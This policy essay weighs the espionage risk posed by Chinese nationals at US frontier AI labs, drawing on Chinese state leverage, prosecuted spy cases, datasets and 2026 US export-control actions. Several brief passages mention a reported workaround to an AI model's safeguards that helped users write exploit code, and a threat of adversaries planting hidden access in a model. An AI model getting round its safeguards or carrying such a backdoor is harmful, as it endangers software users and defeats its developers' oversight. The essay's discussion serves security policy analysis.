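An engineer on a US work visa normally needs a valid passport to extend her stay, and border officers often limit the stay they authorize to the life of the passport. She also needs a valid passport to get a new visa or make an ordinary trip abroad. Its expiry doesn't by itself end her right to stay, and she would probably have time to seek another way to remain, such as permanent residence or asylum. A green-card holder is in a much better position because she can live and work in the United States without a Chinese passport and can apply for an American re-entry permit to travel.

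Withholding a passport renewal is a slow way to apply pressure, and the opportunity is rare because an adult's Chinese passport lasts ten years. It would work best on someone whose passport was about to expire while she waited for a green card. There doesn't seem to be a public case of a consulate offering to renew a passport in return for an employer's technology.

### The scholarship contract

The China Scholarship Council is a government body that pays for Chinese students and scholars to study abroad. Most Chinese students overseas do not receive its funding, but those who do sign a contract that gives the state a formal claim on them and on two other people.

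The terms of China Scholarship Council funding are public. The version CSET translated as *China Scholarship Council Subsidized Study Abroad Agreement* requires recipients to report regularly to a Chinese consulate, which also passes on their funding, and to return to China and work there for two years. Two guarantors are liable if a recipient breaks the agreement. They must be Chinese citizens with fixed jobs, stable income and enough assets to cover the debt. Their liability lasts through the period of study and the two years of service, or six years for a four-year doctorate.

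The council's signing rules require the student and both guarantors to fill in the contract's blanks together in front of a notary. The student must pay a deposit before collecting a visa and plane ticket. The council presumably wanted guarantors it could find and sue, since the 2007 printing of the contract excluded spouses and required a formal change procedure if a guarantor went abroad privately for more than three months while the student was away.

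The reporting duties date back to at least 1996, when rules required scholars to register with the consulate within ten days of arriving and to send it a report on their studies or research every three months. The consulate had to assign someone to stay in touch with the scholar's supervisor or research partner. Scholars also needed the consulate's approval to move to another institution. The reports told Chinese officials which lab each scholar was in and what they were doing there, though a funding body might also reasonably want such reports to check that its students are working.

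Under rules that China's education and finance ministries issued in 2007, state-funded graduate students who don't return from abroad or don't complete the required service must repay the whole grant plus a 30% penalty. On a $100,000 grant, that comes to $130,000. This is a frightening sum for a new graduate, and more so for a relative who signed as guarantor. A researcher at a frontier lab could probably pay it off within a year or two, after which the contract gives the state no further leverage over her.

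The contract is also poorly suited to placing someone in an American company, because a scholar who takes a job at OpenAI instead of going home breaches it. An official could offer to overlook the breach in return for information, but no public case shows this happening. The closest case is that of Xin Wang, a Chinese military scientist who worked at the University of California, San Francisco, with funding from the council. American prosecutors said in 2020 that his supervisor in China had told him to study the layout of the university's lab so that they could copy it. They charged him with visa fraud and dropped the case in 2021. Even if the allegation was true, the instruction came from his military employer and was unrelated to his scholarship debt.

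Some European universities have rejected the China Scholarship Council's contract. Several in Sweden stopped taking students on its scholarships after Swedish press reports in early 2023 about the contract's loyalty clauses and guarantors. In June 2023, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany stopped accepting researchers funded only by the council. In the United States, House committee chairman John Moolenaar pressed seven universities in July 2025 over their partnerships with the council. Ending a partnership prevents new contracts at that university but doesn't help people who have already signed one.

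### Property, pensions and businesses

Carlsson mentions property as well as relatives as a means of pressure. Property might give Chinese officials leverage over, for example, an engineer who bought a flat in Hangzhou before she emigrated. She needs them to register the sale, and she can normally convert only $50,000 a year into foreign currency. If the flat is worth $1 million, much of her savings could remain within reach of the Chinese state for years.

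Becoming a US citizen can make this harder. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, warn that property, shares and bank accounts registered under an old Chinese identity may be difficult to sell, mortgage or pass on. Officials can now compare passport, travel and household registration records across databases, so they are more likely to notice the mismatch. A former citizen may also have to restructure a business in an industry that restricts foreign ownership, such as telecommunications. These are ordinary compliance problems, and Song and Guan don't describe officials using them to make anyone cooperate, but officials could use them as a pretext for pressure.

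Pensions and other benefits give the state less leverage over the typical AI researcher, who is young and may have paid little into the Chinese system. The State Department reports that former citizens who haven't formally cancelled their Chinese citizenship often have to give up their household registration and welfare rights before they can leave China. The loss is real, but officials impose it to resolve a person's status and don't offer to waive it in exchange for help.

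Business owners are more exposed. Local authorities have brought criminal charges against Americans in commercial disputes, and some of those charged won release by settling in favour of the Chinese company. These cases show that detention can be used to extract money or a better deal. None of these cases, and no threat to a flat or a pension, is known to have resulted in an employee handing over a foreign employer's technology.

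### Keeping AI researchers in China

The best-documented restrictions on AI researchers apply to people who work in China. DeepSeek was the first company to face them. By May 2026 other private firms were also asking their top engineers and researchers to hand over passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. The Australian Institute of International Affairs names Alibaba as one of these firms. China has held the passports of academics and state company executives for years, but the focus on AI and private companies is new (Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, 2026). It is unclear whether the restrictions depend on seniority or on the kind of work someone does.

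In 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, for $2 billion. Two of its founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, lived abroad, but in March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned them to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they couldn't leave the country (Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says*, 2026). In April the government ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

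The Manus case is the closest any public case comes to an exit ban that helped China get technology back from an American company. But the technology was Manus's own, and China was trying to stop it from leaving. The reported questions were about investment law, and nothing suggests that officials asked the founders for Meta's secrets.

The government has since put more of this into law. Investment rules in force since July restrict sending technical staff abroad. That month Reuters reported that officials had discussed using national security law against people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology (Zafar, *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*, 2026). Order No. 841 followed in September, and CISTEC thinks it gives a clear legal basis for exit bans like the one on Manus's chief executive. The consultancy Trivium called the order a sign of how serious China is about stopping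 the transfer of key technology (Associated Press, *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security*, 2026). Chinese immigration officials told Global Times that the order won't restrict normal travel.

All of these measures are meant to keep people and knowledge in China. If the government's main plan were to fill American labs with its own researchers, it would hardly be collecting their passports. (It could do both, of course, by holding on to most of them and sending a few.)

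The measures create a new risk for Chinese researchers who have already moved abroad. Suppose an engineer trained models at Alibaba before she joined a lab in San Francisco. Song and Guan say that nobody can be kept in China solely because of their occupation or employer, but they single out AI researchers and employees who join overseas competitors as needing careful review under the technology-transfer rules. If the engineer visits China, the commerce ministry could decide that she took controlled know-how to California and stop her from leaving, with no fixed end date. An intelligence officer could then offer to get the ban lifted if she told him about her new employer's methods. No such case is public, but the regulation is less than three months old.

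## How Chinese intelligence recruits people with access to technology

In the best-documented cases, Chinese intelligence officers recruited people with money, friendship and the promise of a career, often hiding who they worked for. Others stole technology on their own initiative and looked for Chinese backers. Threats against relatives, which Chinese police readily use in Fox Hunt, don't appear in the official accounts of the two most detailed cases, those of the MSS officer Xu Yanjun and the American sailor Jinchao Wei.

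### A lecture in Nanjing

At Xu's trial in Cincinnati, James Olson, a former chief of counterintelligence at the CIA, told the jury that every intelligence service recruits spies by the same "step-by-step process", known as the recruitment cycle. Typically, an officer spots someone with useful access and finds out what the person wants. He gets in touch on an innocent pretext, pays for a small favour and then asks for larger ones. By the time he asks for real secrets, the recruit has often taken money and hidden something from an employer, which makes it harder to back out.

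Xu's job in the Jiangsu state security department was to obtain foreign aviation technology. According to *United States v. Xu* (2024), in which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld his conviction, he and his colleagues invited experts from foreign aviation companies to lecture in China between 2013 and 2018. They paid the experts' travel costs and a fee. Xu called himself Qu Hui and posed as a director of the provincial science association. He generally chose people with connections to China.

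Xu also had help from technical specialists at state-owned aviation companies and the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Before a visit, he told them which technology he wanted. They met the guest, then judged the value of what they had learned and whether to ask for more. An officer who wanted AI secrets could get the same help from a Chinese lab, so an engineer who gave him a worthless report might not fool him for long.

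One of Xu's targets was David Zheng, a GE Aviation engineer who specialized in composite fan blades. In March 2017 a man who said he ran the university's international exchange office contacted Zheng on LinkedIn and invited him to give a talk. Zheng accepted and combined the talk with a visit to his family in China. He warned his host that he couldn't share GE's proprietary information. But he didn't tell GE about the invitation, and before the trip he copied five export-controlled GE training documents to his own computer without permission. After the talk his host paid him $3,500, and Zheng understood that the money came from Xu.

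The FBI questioned Zheng that November, and he agreed to cooperate if he was not prosecuted. From then on, the FBI directed his side of the conversation with Xu. Tromblay recounts that in January 2018 Xu said he was asking his department which technology it was interested in. Xu told Zheng that the earlier files contained "pretty good stuff", and asked him to copy more onto a drive and bring his work computer to Europe. In April Belgian police arrested Xu, who was carrying $7,000 in envelopes. GE put the cost of developing a single engine at $107 million.

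A jury convicted Xu on all counts in November 2021, according to the Justice Department, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years.

Having family in China made Zheng easier to recruit because it gave him a reason to travel there, where Xu wanted to meet him. Nobody had to threaten his family. American agents found photographs of Zheng and his family among the material they seized from Xu and a colleague, but the court doesn't explain what the photographs were for. Xu might have been preparing a threat, or he might have wanted to learn about Zheng's family to help befriend him.

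Xu also couldn't invoke Article 7 while posing as the director of a science association, because telling an engineer about a legal duty to help the intelligence services would have broken his cover. He could have dropped the pretence later, but he would have risked frightening off someone who was already handing over files.

### A student who collected names

The MSS spotted Ji Chaoqun at a job fair in China during the last semester of his aerospace engineering course and gradually drew him in, according to Benesch (2026), the firm of one of his defence lawyers. Ji then went to Chicago to study, where he allegedly swore an oath of allegiance to the ministry, the Associated Press reports in *Ex-Chicago student gets 8 years for spying for Chinese government*.

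Xu assigned Ji to supply biographical information on people the Jiangsu department might recruit, including Chinese nationals working in the United States as engineers and scientists, some of them for defence contractors, according to the Justice Department. Ji enlisted in the US Army Reserves in 2016. In September 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as a Chinese agent and of lying to the Army, but acquitted him of two counts of wire fraud, the Justice Department reported. A judge sentenced him to eight years in prison.

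Ji's task is some of the best public evidence that the MSS looks for Chinese nationals in American technical jobs. The case doesn't show how Xu would have approached the people on the list, though he had approached others by inviting them to give paid lectures.

Ji's motives are harder to determine. His oath suggests loyalty or ambition, while his lawyers say professionals manipulated a promising student. When the security ministry approaches a student in China, he may also feel that he can't safely refuse, even if nobody threatens him.

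Xu and Ji both returned to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024. Beijing has therefore recovered at least one recruit, Ji, which makes the intelligence law's promise to rescue people who help Chinese intelligence a little more believable than it seemed in 2018.

### The sailor and his mother

Jinchao Wei was a machinist's mate on the USS Essex, an amphibious assault ship based in San Diego. He was born in China and was applying for American citizenship when a stranger contacted him on social media on 14 February 2022. The man posed as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state-owned shipbuilder. According to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*, the man wanted Wei to walk the pier each day and report which ships were in dock, and Wei said he would get $500.

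Eight days after the first contact, Wei told a friend in the Navy that he was "no idiot" and that this was obviously espionage. The friend suggested deleting the contact. The next day Wei moved the conversation to an encrypted app that he thought was safer and began to spy.

The requests grew from photographs and ship locations to technical manuals. Over 18 months Wei sold about 60 manuals and received more than $12,000. He sent handwritten receipts to a handler he called "Big Brother Andy". In August 2025 a jury convicted him of six crimes, including espionage, and acquitted him of naturalization fraud.

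At a hearing in August 2023, when the government was trying to keep Wei in custody, prosecutor Fred Sheppard said Wei's mother knew about the arrangement and had encouraged him to continue because it might one day get him a job with the Chinese government (Watson, 2023, *US Navy sailor's mom encouraged him to pass military details to China*). The Justice Department doesn't repeat this in its long summary of the trial evidence, which mentions her only because the handler offered her and Wei a trip to China.

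Wei's mother lived in Wisconsin, out of reach of the Chinese police, and if Sheppard was right, she saw the spying as a career opportunity for her son. That is nearly the opposite of the role parents have in the coercion argument.

At sentencing, Wei's lawyer described him as a young man who wanted to earn money and fit in, according to Courthouse News' *US Navy sailor sentenced for spying for China*. The lawyer said millions of pages of evidence contained no sign of loyalty to China or communism. Wei blamed introversion and loneliness and called his handler a friend, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Former Navy sailor sentenced to 16 years for selling information about ships*. Defendants have a reason to offer sympathetic explanations, but prosecutors also said Wei acted for profit.

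Wei became a US citizen while he was spying, so an employer who judged risk by citizenship would have started trusting him at that point.

Wenheng Zhao, another Chinese-born sailor, got into trouble through a WeChat group about stock investing, according to *Inside The Massive PRC Intelligence Machine Working On US Soil* (Cooper, 2025). Prosecutors said he took nearly $15,000 in bribes. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to about two years in prison.

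Online approaches of this kind take little effort, so an officer can write to a great many people, and it hardly matters if most of them ignore him. *Geostrategically motivated co-option of social media*, a study from the Finnish foreign policy institute FIIA, describes the Chinese authorities' use of LinkedIn as mass recruitment.

### Thieves who came forward themselves

Dongfan "Greg" Chung, an engineer at Rockwell and later Boeing, had volunteered his help by 1979 in a letter to a professor at the Harbin Institute of Technology. Tromblay quotes him as "proud of the achievements by the people's efforts for the motherland" and sorry that he had contributed nothing so far. Patriotism seems to have been his main motive. Chinese aerospace organizations later sent him technical questions. When the FBI searched his house in 2006, it found more than 250,000 pages of documents from defence contractors,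 some of them in a crawl space. A judge convicted him of economic espionage in 2009.

In other cases, people act out of both patriotism and ambition. Yu Long, who worked at a research centre owned by United Technologies, applied to the Thousand Talents Program, which offered scientists salaries and research money to work in China. He wrote that he wanted to "help China to mature its own aircraft engines". In November 2014 he tried to fly to China with documents about the engines of two American fighter jets.

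Xiaorong You, a chemist at Coca-Cola, stole trade secrets for money. She had access to formulas for safer can linings that had cost several companies about $120 million to develop. She agreed to pass them to a Chinese company, which would pay her and help her win Thousand Talents and provincial awards. She photographed her screen to get around Coca-Cola's security software, then took a job at Eastman Chemical, partly to steal more. She and her Chinese partner received millions of dollars in government grants for a new company. A jury convicted her in 2021.

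Linwei Ding, the convicted former Google engineer, is the nearest equivalent in AI. In 2023, while working for Google, he applied to a Chinese talent programme and founded his own company in China. The Chinese government announces which technologies it wants and rewards people who bring them, so a thief who wants to get rich can serve the state's aims without any officer threatening or even recruiting him.

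### What the datasets count

Three researchers or groups have tried to look beyond individual cases, but combining their totals makes no sense because they count such different things.

The *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), by the Washington think tank CSIS, listed 152 publicly reported cases, and the updated version lists 224. Of the incidents whose actor and intent CSIS could identify, it classifies 49% as directly involving Chinese military or government employees, 41% as the work of private Chinese citizens and 10% as the work of others, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. But 46% of the incidents involved hacking, mostly by people linked to the state, so many of the Chinese citizens in the survey never worked for an American company or even entered the United States.

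The two versions of the CSIS list also give very different answers on how often China recruits foreigners. The 2022 version put the share of cases involving non-Chinese actors at 33%, or about 50 of 152, while the later version put it at 10%, or about 22 of 224. The number could hardly have fallen while the list grew, so CSIS must have changed how it classifies cases. The older percentages add up to more than 100, which suggests that one case could fall into two categories.

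Nicholas Eftimiades, a former CIA analyst, keeps a larger collection of cases. His *The 5 Faces Of Chinese Espionage* (2020) analysed 595 cases and found that 435 of them, or 73%, targeted technology or information that Chinese policy documents had named as goals. Employees of state-owned companies committed about 23%. Cooper reported that Eftimiades had 855 cases by February 2025 and attributed half to the MSS and almost 30% to the military. Small Wars Journal's *Understanding Chinese Espionage Through 900 Cases* (2025) put the collection at about 900 that April.

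Eftimiades's figures suggest that Chinese spying follows national plans. They can't show what share of thefts the state directs, because he included only cases he considered "sanctioned and abetted" by the Communist Party, a standard that should exclude an engineer who stole purely for himself.

In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), Nowrasteh, who directs immigration research at the libertarian Cato Institute, counted 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019. The count excludes hackers working from abroad. Nowrasteh found that 276 of these people spied for China, of whom 171 (62%) were born in China and 24% in the United States.

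Several of Nowrasteh's coding rules affect what these numbers mean:

- Birthplace is not citizenship. The 171 include people who had become American, so the share who were Chinese nationals must be lower than 62% if the other figures are right.
- Nowrasteh assumes that foreign-born spies worked for their home country unless something indicates otherwise. Someone who stole a trade secret to start a company in Shanghai counts as a spy for China.
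- More than half of the 1,485 broke arms export laws, and many of those had nothing to do with intelligence. Without them, the number who spied for China falls from 276 to 175.

The data also bear on the Harris brothers' claim that the MSS targets people by ethnicity. Nowrasteh found only five American-born spies of Chinese ancestry in 30 years, for any country. CSIS similarly concludes that nationality helps to predict espionage but ethnicity doesn't, and that Americans of Chinese descent are very unlikely to be recruited. The MSS may well approach many of them, as the brothers' sources believe, but few of the people in the records said yes. (How much the higher figures for Chinese nationals should matter to an employer depends on how many honest Chinese nationals there are.)

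| | CSIS | Eftimiades | Nowrasteh |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | 224 incidents since 2000, including hacking | 595 cases in 2020, 855 by February 2025 | 276 people who spied for China on US soil, 1990–2019 |
| Chinese actors | 41% private Chinese citizens, 49% state employees | No share published in his 2020 summary | 62% born in China |
| State direction | State employees directly involved in 49% | Assumed in every case | No separate figure |
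| Coercion | No figure | Asserted, with no figure | No figure |

The bottom row matters most to the argument about AI labs. CSIS says that Chinese intelligence usually recruits agents with "sex or money", though it considers Chinese nationals more vulnerable to coercion when they have close family in China. Eftimiades writes that the state threatens citizens with severe punishment if status and money don't persuade them. He has read hundreds of cases, but he doesn't say in his summary how many of them involved a threat.

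### Are insiders the greater danger?

Tromblay ranks insiders as the most damaging channel for Chinese economic espionage, and argues that long-serving ones do particular harm because they can keep supplying new material, while material from a single theft is soon out of date. This applies well to AI, where stolen models and methods date quickly.

But Tromblay doesn't compare the losses from insiders with those from hacking, and CSIS calls hacking China's preferred method. Insiders can also help hackers. In 2013 an officer from the Jiangsu department met an employee of a French aerospace company's Suzhou office and gave him malware, which the employee installed on the company's computers from a USB drive. The office's IT manager then told the department about the company's investigation of the break-in. Both employees worked in China, where the MSS could easily reach them, so the case is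 better evidence of the risk of running an office in Suzhou than of the risk of employing Chinese engineers in California.

Better evidence on the value of spying comes from the Cold War. The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson compared East German intelligence records with the productivity of the West German industries the spies targeted. They estimated that without industrial espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. According to Nowrasteh's summary of their work, a fairly small number of high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain. This supports the Harris brothers' view that one good secret can matter more than a large number of documents. The stolen technology eventually became too advanced for East German industry to use, but Chinese AI labs are close enough to the frontier to avoid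 this problem.

Tromblay also disputes an old idea that China collects secrets haphazardly, like thousands of tourists each bringing home a grain of sand from a beach. He infers that someone was coordinating three Chinese cases because they all involved Apple's self-driving car project. That is possible, but Chinese carmakers were hiring from Apple at the time, and several engineers could have independently decided to take secrets to impress a new employer.

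### Would a court record show a threat?

Court records don't include engineers who refuse a threat and tell nobody, or those who give in and never get caught. If an engineer goes to the FBI, agents may use the engineer's contact with the Chinese intelligence officer to learn about the officer, and keep the case quiet to protect the engineer's family. Zheng's cooperation became public largely because the United States managed to arrest Xu and put him on trial.

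Even in court, a defendant might not mention threats because their parents are still in China. The defendant also has little legal incentive to speak, since American courts generally accept duress as a defence only when someone faces an immediate threat of death or serious injury and has no reasonable way out. A warning that a father may lose his pension wouldn't qualify. A lawyer could still mention it when asking for a shorter sentence, perhaps in a sealed filing.

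These are good reasons not to treat the lack of coerced cases as proof that there are none. They don't show that there are many, and some of them are weaker than they look. One would expect at least some defendants facing long sentences to mention a threat openly, particularly those whose families had already left China. Wei's lawyers, who asked for two and a half years, argued from his youth, his loneliness and his difficult childhood. (His case isn't much of a test, however, because his mother was in Wisconsin.)

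Nowrasteh thinks the U.S. government handles few spies in secret, because prosecutors like to announce their successes and agencies need to justify their budgets. This is convincing for people the government wants to punish, but less so for people who came forward as victims, since nobody would prosecute them. Still, American officials have been warning about coercion for years, and a well-documented victim willing to speak would greatly help their case.

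The evidence from Xu's phones avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on a frightened engineer talking. The FBI recovered documents and messages about his work from phones that he and a colleague were carrying, although someone remotely wiped one of the four. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit describes aliases, invitations, payments and technical questions, but doesn't mention a threat to anyone's relatives. If Xu had normally used threats, prosecutors would have had good reason to show them to the jury. He was only one officer, though, and his department stood to lose a steady supply of visiting experts if they learned that it threatened people like them.

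Recruitment at AI labs could be different, because the payments in these cases were small. Zheng got $3,500 for his lecture, and Wei earned about $700 a month. A researcher at a frontier lab may make more than that in a day or two, so an officer who began by offering a lecture fee might not tempt them. If Eftimiades is right that threats come after money and status have failed, the best-paid engineers are the most likely to face them.

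But an officer could try rewards first. China can offer a researcher a laboratory, a chief scientist's title or the money to start a company. Ding and You sought rewards of that kind without anyone forcing them.

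## What nationality tells an employer, and what vetting can do

An employer's estimate of whether someone will steal depends heavily on how rare compromised employees are. CSIS, the Washington think tank, concluded from its list of cases that nationality helps to predict espionage. But the list covers only known incidents and who was behind them, so an employer can't use it to work out how rare compromised employees are.

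### A lab with 5,000 employees

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has published real ones. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, 1,000 of them Chinese nationals. Suppose also that one in 200 of the Chinese nationals and one in 1,000 of the other employees is compromised, meaning that they pass secrets to a foreign state or would if it asked. The example therefore assumes much of what supporters of a nationality rule claim, since Chinese nationals are five times as likely to be compromised.

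The lab has five compromised Chinese nationals and four compromised employees of other nationalities. If it removes all 1,000 of its Chinese nationals, it loses 995 innocent people, or 199 for each compromised one. It also keeps the other four compromised employees, who are 44% of the total. At the lower rate, an average of one of the 1,000 replacements will be compromised too, so the lab goes from nine compromised employees to five.

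Other rates give very different results:

| Compromised Chinese nationals | Compromised others | Innocent people excluded per compromised person | Compromised people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 80% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,999 | 44% |
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 199 | 44% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 49 | 17% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 4% |

If a rule excludes Chinese nationals, the number of innocent people excluded for each compromised one depends only on how common compromise is among Chinese nationals. Even with solid evidence that they are five times as risky as their colleagues, an employer wouldn't know whether that number was 199 or 1,999.

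If one in ten Chinese nationals were compromised, a nationality rule would be hard to oppose on security grounds. No public evidence suggests a rate anywhere near that. The Harris brothers claim that China has penetrated every frontier lab, but a single spy in each lab would make that true, so the claim doesn't help to choose between the rows. Nowrasteh found 171 people born in China who spied for it on American soil over 30 years, a tiny fraction of the China-born people who lived in the United States in that time. But most China-born residents had no access to valuable secrets, and some spies never get caught, so the rate inside a frontier lab could be much higher.

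### The cost of one theft

A supporter of the rule can reply that excluding 199 innocent people is acceptable if a single theft is bad enough. Suppose that stolen weights would cost $10 billion, the price of a frontier model in the Harris brothers' hypothetical, and that each compromised employee has a 10% chance of getting them out. The chance of at least one theft is about 61% with nine compromised employees and about 41% with five. The rule therefore avoids an expected loss of about $2 billion, or $2 million for each of the 1,000 people it excludes.

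If the lab loses more than $2 million by replacing a Chinese employee with the next best candidate, the rule costs more than it saves. That seems likely for a leading researcher but not for someone in accounts. If a theft would cost $100 billion, the break-even point rises to $20 million a person, and a broad ban starts to look financially sensible. For a $1 billion theft, it falls to $200,000. None of these sums includes the harm to the 995 innocent people.

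Estimates of what China would gain from stealing an American model vary widely. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a policy paper on the security of frontier AI, puts China's AI industry roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Stealing a model that is already on sale might save Chinese developers about that much time. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argues that an unreleased model would be worth much more. Chinese developers could use it to speed up their own AI research or distil its abilities into smaller models that need fewer of the chips America restricts, and the Chinese military could use it too.

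Much of this loss would fall on the country rather than the lab. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, Nevo gives the example of an adversary that plants hidden access in a model for use in wartime, which wouldn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime. A lab will therefore spend too little on security if it considers only its own losses. But a government that focuses only on the danger of theft will be too willing to exclude the people who build the models.

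### How many researchers come from China

The labs don't publish how many Chinese nationals they employ, so most writers rely on figures for the wider field. In a July 2026 analysis for Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That group includes naturalized Americans and people from countries other than China.

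They also cite MacroPolo's figure of 38%, but they describe it differently from Mahmood. Mahmood used it for the share of top researchers at *American* institutions who took their first degree in China. Khawam and Schnabel apply it to everyone who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, and say the share was 29% five years earlier. It is unlikely that both are right. The MacroPolo survey dates from 2022, so Mahmood's version is more likely to be correct.

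Sheehan's estimate that researchers from China do a quarter to a third of American AI research is in the same range. If 38% of the imaginary lab's employees were Chinese nationals, a nationality rule would catch more of the compromised people, missing only about a quarter of them, but it would also remove 1,890 innocent people. A lab that depends more on Chinese researchers would reduce its risk more by excluding them, but it would also lose more of its staff.

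China would probably benefit from some of that loss. Khawam and Schnabel note that Xi Jinping wants China to have a competitive advantage in talent by 2035. They add that Beijing recruits through programmes such as Qiming and has courted leading researchers with no ties to China. So far China has struggled to attract foreigners, even though, as The Straits Times reports, the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire them. An exclusion rule would give experienced Chinese researchers in America a reason to leave.

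### Washington's two-week experiment

In 2026 the US government considered a nationality rule for all the labs and briefly imposed one on a single company. Administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models, The Information reported, but industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that President Trump issued on 2 June. The text of the proposal isn't public, so it is unclear whether officials would have treated a Canadian differently from a Chinese national. The order relied on voluntary cooperation and, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026), stated that the government was not creating a licensing regime for AI models.

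A few days later the president took a milder approach to the labs' staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, to help secure the most advanced AI. This may include sharing intelligence about threats, testing defences and "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum doesn't mention employees' nationality, and no company has to accept. The deadline passed in early October, but no agency appears to have said publicly whether it is helping any lab vet staff.

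On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter that led it to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide. According to another Bloomberg report, carried by News Times (2026), the company had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access, or face criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, including those who had helped build the models.

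The department was responding to a reported way around the models' safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites public reports that another American company had told officials about it. Anyone who used the workaround could get help finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The restriction covered the foreign employees because of the deemed-export rule, not because the department had found a spy among them.

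The letter stretched that rule in several ways. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote use of software isn't one. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have that power now. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but it restricted foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter struck down.

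Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* pointed out that applying the same restriction to every lab might make developing frontier models illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. Other companies had the same worry. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which summarized reporting by The Information.

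The department relaxed its restrictions on employees first. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its "foreign national employees". The quoted passage makes no exception for Chinese nationals. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate. Officials could easily have excluded Anthropic's Chinese staff here if they had thought them an unacceptable danger. But they may have been in a hurry to end the dispute, and their main concern had been outsiders. On 30 June a further letter ended the licence requirement for both models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

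No measure made public by early December appears to bar or cap Chinese nationals at frontier labs. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the president in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration also has a framework for advanced models that amounts to a licensing system. As of October, the administration had not published it, and outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. The 30 June letter applied only to Anthropic's two models, so any lab could still receive an order like the first one.

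### Control plans and graded vetting

Khawam and Schnabel wrote their July analysis in response to these events. They want labs to adopt technology control plans, which defence contractors and chip companies have used for decades. These are written rules on who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

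AI labs would have to adapt the information security element. A contractor can protect a controlled document by recording who opens it, but an AI model can produce new controlled information on request. A lab's internal models are also usually more capable and less restricted than the ones it sells. Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend that labs log what employees ask these models and what the models answer.

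They would match the vetting to the damage a person could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- Those who use unreleased models, or test models for dangerous biological or hacking abilities, would get a closer review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous scrutiny. Labs could borrow from the guidelines for government security clearances, which consider foreign influence and financial vulnerability, and could keep checking people after they start work.

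The closer review has a precedent in the arms-export rules. Under those rules, nationality alone doesn't prevent a foreign company's employee from seeing American defence technology. The company can instead screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, which include regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion.

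This test is better than a passport check because it covers the ties that create leverage. But a Chinese researcher who phones her parents every Sunday and flies home each spring has continuing contact with Chinese nationals and travels regularly to China. If reviewers counted those facts alone, they would flag nearly every Chinese employee, in effect screening by nationality. They would have to ask more specific questions, such as whether an employee's relative works for the security services, or whether someone in China has taken an unusual interest in the employee's job.

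Export law also defines the wrong group for this purpose. Khawam and Schnabel write mainly about "foreign persons", a category that excludes green-card holders and naturalized Americans. If the state's leverage comes from relatives, it can apply to them too, so a lab should review everyone in a sensitive role. That would also reduce the lab's legal risk under discrimination law.

The law in California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, makes this kind of review harder. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see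 a counterintelligence assessment.

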